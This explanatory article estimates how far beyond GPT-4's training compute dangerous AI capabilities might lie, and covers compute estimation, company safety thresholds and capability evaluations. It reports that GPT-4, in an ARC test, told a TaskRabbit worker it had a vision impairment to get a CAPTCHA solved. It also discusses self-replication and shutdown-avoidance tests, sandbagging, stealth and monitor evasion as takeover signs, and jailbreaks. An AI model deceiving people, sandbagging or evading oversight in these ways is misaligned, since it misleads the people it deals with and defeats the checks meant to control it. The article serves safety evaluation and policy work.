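# How Far Beyond GPT-4 Scale AI Models Become Capable of Catastrophe

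## GPT-4, training compute and the question of the next tenfold steps

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It outperformed earlier language models and soon became the reference point for asking how much more computation a developer would have to use in training before a model could cause a catastrophe or help people cause one. Such catastrophes include attacks with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that nobody can shut down any more. People usually measure the increase in computation in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a hundredfold increase and six are a millionfold increase.

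### How developers train a language model

A language model consists of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a network. Developers train it in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the model over a huge body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that comes next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The model learns some chemistry and programming without being taught them directly, because they help it predict text about chemistry and code.

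The second stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into something that answers questions and follows instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, describes the procedure. Contractors wrote example answers and ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which outputs people would prefer, then adjusted GPT-4 by reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs that the second model rated highly.

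In 2023 this second stage, post-training, affected GPT-4's behavior more than its abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. But the International AI Safety Report found that improvements now come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

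### Counting the operations

A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or one addition. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

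For language models a short formula gives a good approximation of the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) sets out the reasoning. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, in which the program works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as much computation, or another 4 FLOP. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, chiefly part of the attention operation, by which the model relates tokens to one another. For networks that use only some of their parameters on any one token, the formula must be adjusted to count only the active ones.

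GPT-3 is a convenient example because OpenAI published the inputs to the calculation. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so the total training compute is 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

Because the formula multiplies parameters by tokens, a model with ten times the training compute need not be ten times as large. A developer who increases both in equal proportion needs only about 3.2 times as many of each.

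### Where GPT-4 stands

OpenAI never published the corresponding numbers for GPT-4. In its technical report, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and the make-up of its data, citing competition and "the safety implications of large-scale models". The commonly used figure, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is an outside estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 in its list of the largest models.

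Without parameter and token counts, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute from the hardware. The method multiplies the number of chips, the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak reached in practice, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. For GPT-4, the first two inputs rest on secondhand reporting, so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the database's documentation, uses the model as its example of a "Speculative" estimate, a grade whose 90 percent confidence interval extends a factor of 31 in each direction. The list of large models grades the same estimate "Low-precision", which indicates less uncertainty.

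Inflection provides a rough cross-check, having reported that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least 10^25 FLOP, as its predecessor did. If that assumption is right and Inflection knew how much compute GPT-4 had used, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is reasonably close to the main estimate. Still, any figure such as "a hundred times GPT-4" is uncertain because the baseline is. If the baseline is wrong by a factor of three, the figure is off by about half an order of magnitude.

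Training compute grew by a factor of about 10,000 from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. GPT-3 took roughly 160 times as much (2.2 orders of magnitude), and GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3 (1.8 orders). Over that range, models went from producing rudimentary, often incoherent text to passing professional exams.

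GPT-4's improvement over its immediate predecessor, GPT-3.5, was uneven. On a simulated American bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10 percent. On the biology olympiad's semifinal exam, the score rose from about the 32nd percentile to the 99th. But both models rated below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and both got the same low grade in Advanced Placement English literature. All these scores are from OpenAI's own tests.

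The table continues the scale upward from GPT-4. Its last column shows how long each run would take on GPT-4's hardware, starting with the original run, which lasted 90 to 100 days according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

| Tenfold steps beyond GPT-4 | Multiple of GPT-4 | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on GPT-4's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
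| 0 | 1 | 2 × 10^25 | about 3 months |
| 1 | 10 | 2 × 10^26 | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 100 | 2 × 10^27 | 26 years |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^28 | 260 years |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2 × 10^29 | 2,600 years |
| 6 | 1 million | 2 × 10^31 | 260,000 years |
| 8 | 100 million | 2 × 10^33 | 26 million years |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2 × 10^35 | 2.6 billion years |

Developers buy more and faster chips instead of waiting. Lee estimates that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data center had the capacity for 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. Four tenfold steps beyond GPT-4 would match the increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and in 2024 Epoch AI judged a run of that size technically feasible by 2030. Placing the danger in the bottom rows of the table, however, implies that training runs will not reach it for a long time.

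A model's name is a poor guide to its training compute. Up to GPT-4, each new number in OpenAI's series meant about 100 times as much compute. GPT-5 then used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Yet the gain in ability from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was similar to the previous one. Epoch AI compared the models by time horizon, one measure of ability, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

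### How the question arose in 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the following months testing it. More than 50 outside experts took part, and some looked for abilities that could do large-scale damage. OpenAI mostly reported their findings on an early version of the model with few safeguards, because it gave a better idea of what GPT-4 could do without restrictions.

The testers put a set of questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI thought this would matter most to people without scientific training. The model could also alter some known biochemical compounds, but the testers could not get it to design new ones. Many answers were too vague or impractical to use, and long multi-step answers were the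 most likely to contain errors. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to build such a weapon, since an attacker also needs materials and laboratory equipment. The testers did not estimate how likely anyone was to attempt it.

The results in cybersecurity were weaker. GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities when the source code fit into its input, but it did poorly at writing programs to exploit them. It drafted convincing phishing emails if someone supplied background on the target.

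In a separate test, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, examined whether GPT-4, acting on its own, could acquire resources, copy itself and make itself harder to stop. ARC placed the model in a simple program loop that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The program was assumed to start on a rented server with a little money. ARC broke the problem down into tasks, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people online for small jobs. In one trial the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an errand-hiring site, to have a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) solved. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the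 answer.

The episode became famous, but overall ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The test had two serious gaps. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for these tasks, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer inputs and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and the released version.

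Later that year, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at ARC named the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, and tested four language-model agents on twelve tasks. In a summary, *ARC Evals new report*, the team thought it "highly unlikely" that casual users without access to fine-tuning could bring GPT-4 close to the threshold. They cautioned that better prompts and surrounding software made a significant difference, and that a developer's routine fine-tuning could unintentionally raise these abilities.

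The tests suggested that GPT-4 itself was not catastrophically dangerous, but they revealed much less about what the next model would be like. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's average error on a body of code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, but it conceded in the technical report that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

This gap was central to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale threats to humanity. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. According to The Decoder, early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary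 Marcus. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

The signatories did not estimate how far beyond GPT-4 the danger lay. They argued that nobody could know, because laboratories were racing to build ever larger systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They wanted laboratories to stop at the scale they had reached until there were shared safety rules and outside experts to audit them. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and replied that this point had arrived. The letter did not define "more powerful", which could mean more compute or more ability, though in 2023 the two still rose more or less together. No general pause followed, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had listed xAI's Grok-3 at about 22 times GPT-4's compute.

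### Why one number cannot settle it

In the first tests, GPT-4 already saved a novice some time in weapons research, but it was poor at writing working exploits and failed at replicating itself. There is no reason to expect these abilities to become dangerous at the same amount of compute. A model's abilities also depend on its tools, which can extend what it does without any additional training compute. One of OpenAI's testers connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and a synthesis planner, and it then found purchasable alternatives to a leukemia drug. This example was harmless, but the same steps could have been used for a dangerous substance.

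The other difficulty is deciding what to count. All the figures above are raw compute, the number of operations, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. In 2024 Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, at a time when fine-tuning usually used around 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. Effective compute is meant to account for such progress by multiplying the raw count by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data since some reference year.

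By late 2026 the choice between the two measures made a large difference. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of ability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a later clarification that the total includes post-training. Because the disclosure covered only most of the models, others may have used more. Since 10^26 is only about five times the estimate for GPT-4, some of the leading models of 2026 had not, in raw compute, completed the first step in the table.

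A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, using methods a hundred times as efficient as those of 2023, would be 0.4 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 in raw compute and 2.4 orders beyond it in effective compute. Someone who expects catastrophe "two orders of magnitude past GPT-4" would call the model safe by the first measure and dangerous by the second.

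## Which capabilities count as catastrophic, and how their presence is judged

An estimate that puts catastrophe two orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 means little unless it specifies which ability would cause the catastrophe. AI developers have written the most detailed specifications in their published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have such a policy. The core of each policy is a set of capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would require stronger safeguards if a model had them.

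AI companies' frameworks set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, uses a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves "catastrophic" for the worst outcomes, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would meet only the threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

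### The thresholds in 2026

The table compares the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April 2026, and Anthropic's wording from July 2026. OpenAI still applied its framework in September 2026, although it had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise it. The framework has two levels. "High" capabilities significantly increase existing dangers, and OpenAI requires safeguards against them before release. "Critical" capabilities create unprecedented dangers and require safeguards while the model is still in development.

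| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human intervention | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them. New weapons: substitutes for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
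| Cyberattack | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal | No threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Automation of AI research | High: equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can replace any Google team that works on AI capabilities at comparable cost |
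| Autonomous replication | Research topic, no threshold | No threshold | No separate threshold |
| Takeover by an AI | Exploratory tiers for loss of control | Could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company cannot rule out its undermining human control |

For biological and chemical weapons, the expertise required depends largely on whether the weapon already exists. A novice making a known agent needs existing knowledge, and a model can help by explaining it and working out why a laboratory step failed. Anthropic estimates that perhaps a few hundred specialists have the expertise to develop a new weapon. Its threshold for new weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, and a weapon whose consequences would match or exceed those of COVID-19. This wording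 dates from May 2026; the March 2025 version concerned state programs with moderate resources. Google DeepMind has a single critical level covering biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. In April 2026 it added a lower, "tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's highest level, Critical, refers to zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about and so cannot have fixed. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks.

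Anthropic includes automated AI research, though it hurts nobody directly, because it could speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats would develop very quickly. Anthropic counts a doubling of the pace as dramatic acceleration. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9, or 81-fold. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up relative to 2024, sustained for several months, unless the model already qualifies as a superhuman researcher. A threefold speed-up could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

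Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 to exclude cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It did so because it wants the threshold to mark the onset of dramatic self-improvement. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Forecasts from 2023 of when AI models would be able to replicate autonomously concern a danger that Anthropic and OpenAI no longer use as a threshold on its own. ARC tested GPT-4 for this ability, and in 2023 Anthropic treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later Anthropic made it a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it no longer thought the levels of ability it had first considered required those safeguards. OpenAI made it a research topic in April 2025, saying that nobody had yet worked out the threat in enough detail.

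For takeover, the companies look for abilities that a model would need in order to take over. Google DeepMind looks for situational awareness, the ability to discover and use details of the model's own deployment, and for stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. Anthropic also considers the model's position, and its threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. In the near term, Anthropic is mostly concerned with models used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Both thresholds are far below the ability to take over. A model crosses Anthropic's when sabotage becomes plausible, and Google DeepMind's when the company can no longer rule out a loss of control. OpenAI's top tier for loss of control is much more demanding. It requires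 a model to outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, evade monitoring, and acquire resources while people are actively trying to stop it.

### From tests to a decision

To judge whether a new model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, a company starts from a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about, and tests what it can of each step. It cannot test the whole process, because that would mean making the weapon. OpenAI divides the process into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent, and has specialists write tests that cover tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

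Developers first run automated tests, which are inexpensive proxies whose scores should rise and fall with the dangerous ability. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" designed to flag a model that may reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform at its best, a process called elicitation. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffold (software that lets a model plan, use tools and work through a task in steps). Somebody may still get better results later, so OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) listed better prompts, tools, scaffolds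 and fine-tuning data, and teamwork between AI systems, as ways to improve a finished model at little cost. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than in real use. In that case OpenAI would look for a way to elicit the hidden ability or assume a cautious upper bound.

If the automated results leave doubt, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can ask outside evaluators, laboratories, or experts who probe the model by hand to study it more closely. The committee then weighs the test scores along with all the other evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

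A model's ability to speed up AI research is in one respect easier to judge than its ability to help terrorists, because a company can observe its own research but not a terrorist group's progress. Google DeepMind does not expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research, so it can test for this ability by checking whether its own research has accelerated.

### Uplift trials

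The most direct evidence about misuse by people comes from an uplift trial. Researchers recruit participants who resemble the attackers they are worried about and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use the model, while the other has only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Everyone attempts the same harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, such as a laboratory procedure on a safe organism. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model, and the uplift is the difference between the groups' scores. OpenAI addressed a similar question in 2023 when it compared GPT-4 with search engines, but its testers compared answers, which does not show whether a novice could have acted on them.

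Such trials are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small, and a small trial that finds "no significant uplift" is weak evidence of safety. If 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it, the success rate rises from 20 to 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +27 percentage points. The model might be useless or might more than double a novice's chances. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to roughly 5 to 15 points.

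The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. OpenAI defines its threshold for novices relative to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind relative to a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which would include GPT-4. If the comparison group could use last year's chatbot instead, each new model might show only a small uplift while the total help available to an attacker kept growing.

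Trial participants also have some advantages over attackers, since they don't need to hide their purchases or avoid the police. But they have less time, because a determined attacker can keep trying for months after a trial would have ended.

### Showing an ability and failing to rule it out

Most proxy tests are easier than the real task. If a model cannot explain why a laboratory step failed, and testers elicited its best performance, it will be little use as a coach for a novice, but it could explain every failure correctly and still be unable to get a novice through months of practical work. OpenAI acknowledges that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

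As models improve, they pass the easy tests. The company can then no longer rule out a dangerous ability, even though it has no proof that the model has it. In some cases, OpenAI has treated a threshold as crossed at this point, without direct evidence.

OpenAI made both kinds of finding about a model called Astra in 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.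 Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it then broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

This is far stronger evidence than a high benchmark score, because the model performed the dangerous task itself. Deciding whether it met the threshold still took some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and OpenAI's published examples were a browser and an operating system.

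The two standards of evidence can lead to different estimates of how far beyond GPT-4 scale a catastrophic capability appears. A company that acts as soon as it cannot rule out an ability may declare that a model has crossed a threshold at a scale where the ability does not yet exist. Poor elicitation delays detection, since a model may have the ability for some time before anyone elicits it. The training compute of the first model declared over a threshold is therefore a rough marker of where the danger begins.

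### Capability and risk

All these thresholds describe what a model can do, not how likely anyone is to come to harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood of a given harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The equivalent for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a certain size by more than a set number of percentage points.

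Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that had to stay below a risk limit would be tempted to produce low estimates. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

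The risk from a model can change greatly while its capabilities stay the same. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 people a year try to make a weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 1 percent. If a model raises each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, the yearly figure rises to about 9.5 percent. If safeguards then stop 95 of the 100 from getting any help from the model, it falls to about 1.4 percent.

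According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), safeguards allowed the company to release Astra two days after rating it Critical. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In the company's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. It failed to refuse about one in twelve, so OpenAI also relies on separate programs that watch for misuse.

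The risk also depends on how well people can defend against attacks. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches its cyber threshold, partly because automated defences and changes in people's behaviour could make attacks less effective. Access to the model can matter even more, because once a developer publishes its parameters or a thief copies them, others may be able to remove the safeguards. Google DeepMind also considers whether a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker protection, in which case its own release adds little risk. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the total risk can become high even though each company considers its own share small. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, whatever its competitors are doing.

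Anthropic's policy now focuses more on risk. The original version required safeguards for each capability level, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead recommended that developers make a strong argument that a dangerous model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. It does not promise to follow this recommendation if competitors do not.

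### Why the distances from GPT-4 differ

Helping a novice make a known weapon requires a comparatively small improvement on GPT-4. In 2023 the model already saved time on weapons research, though its long, multi-step answers were unreliable. A later model had to become more accurate and better at troubleshooting, while the novice would still do the physical work and supply the materials and determination.

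To meet Anthropic's definition by fully automating AI research, a model has to replace every research scientist and engineer in the company, so whether it qualifies depends on the part of the job it does worst. A model does not qualify if it does 95 percent of the work but the rest still needs people, or if it can do everything but needs twenty times the budget.

OpenAI's own assessments support the same conclusion. In June 2025, OpenAI was preparing for models to reach its High level in biology. It first placed a model, Astra, at its Critical level in September 2026, and did so for cyberattacks, not self-improvement. People who expect danger one order of magnitude beyond GPT-4 and people who expect it many orders beyond could both be right, since the first group may be thinking of the novice and the second of the automated laboratory.

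The dangers are linked, however, because automated research would shorten the time to all the others. Effective compute takes a little over four years to rise by four orders of magnitude at the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, but only about two years at 81-fold yearly growth.

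## How much training compute models have used since GPT-4, and what limits it

Companies seldom publish how much compute they used to train their leading models, so most claims about how far a model is beyond GPT-4 scale rely on outside estimates. In December 2026, many outsiders' estimates for Anthropic's models turned out to be too high.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

The most reliable way to estimate a model's training compute is to multiply its number of parameters by the number of tokens of text it was trained on, then multiply by six. Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4.

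If the developer keeps those numbers secret, an estimator can start from the hardware, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4. Suppose a company trains a model on 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Their combined peak is 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second, but chips are idle for much of a training run while data reaches them. At 40 percent utilisation, the actual rate is 1.6 × 10^20. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, so the run uses about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 60 times as much as GPT-4.

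That peak speed assumes that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers (FP8). The 16-bit format BF16 is more precise, but an H100 performs only about half as many BF16 operations per second, so the same chips would total about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in the same three months. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, FP8 is 4.4 times as fast as BF16, according to a LessWrong comment by Vladimir Nesov, who analyses AI hardware on the forum. Operations in either format count equally towards a FLOP total, so an estimator who has the right number of chips but assumes the wrong format can be off by a factor of two or four.

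For models whose hardware is also unknown, Epoch AI has estimated training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the amount of compute at which each curve reaches the new model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

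This method also tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models, because it relies on a curve fitted to older models and developers keep learning to get higher scores from the same compute. Epoch AI used it for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but declined to use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also does not use the method for reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer. The resulting estimates are not evidence of how ability depends on compute, since the method assumes a relationship between the two.

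Remarks about cost can narrow estimates of a model's training compute. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. According to a statement on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic also said that the model did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger.

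### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Compute for the largest training runs grew much faster, but those runs did not always produce the best models.

Two larger models appeared in February 2025: Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Grok 3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists it as the first model above 10^26. GPT-4.5's compute is less certain. Epoch AI's list puts it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only three times as much as GPT-4. But later in 2025, Epoch AI guessed that GPT-4.5 had cost slightly less to train than xAI's next model, Grok 4, which cost around $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI paid similar prices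 for its compute, GPT-4.5 took well over 10^26 FLOP, and the figure in the list is several times too low.

Neither OpenAI nor xAI got a clear lead from the extra compute. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Grok 4 did not seem much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result".

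OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains that developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, but around September 2024 researchers found ways to use far more compute effectively in post-training, by teaching models to reason at length. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving on pretraining a rough estimate based on limited data.

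Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had neither the time nor the spare compute to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Experiments take longer on a larger model, and post-training on that scale needs many good exercises, which take time to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

Chips were also scarce. You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 of them at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000. He estimated that a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would need about 800,000 H100s for months. That figure is higher partly because the run would be twice as large, and partly because he scaled it up from GPT-4's A100 chips, which have no 8-bit floating-point format. Using half the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", he said, because OpenAI also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

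All these figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Final runs accounted for a minority of R&D compute at three companies Epoch AI examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. It is also unclear what to count when a large model writes training text for a smaller one, because the large model's compute contributed to the result but does not appear in the smaller model's total.

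### Anthropic's disclosure

Epoch AI expected OpenAI to start increasing training compute again with GPT-6, and other analysts expected a similar increase from Anthropic. Outside estimates of the training compute for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, ranged from about 5 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. These estimates relied largely on how many chips Anthropic appeared to have.

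On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), following a similar step by OpenAI. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Sam McCandlish said at almost the same time that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less. He added that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need.

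Anthropic gave no total for any single model, and Kaplan's chart plots loss against time, so it does not show compute. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and the most likely ones are Mythos and Fable, the most capable models. McCandlish's statement also did not cover Anthropic's unreleased models. Kaplan's charts include three of these, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on the market, according to 机器之心.

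Estimates of training compute can change a lot when there is little evidence about hardware, as Nesov's revision in the reply to backslashN shows. He had estimated that pretraining the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit format, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, and had based the models' size partly on Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins. After the disclosure, he guessed that Anthropic had used half as many chips and the 16-bit format. Each change halves the estimate, reducing it to about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

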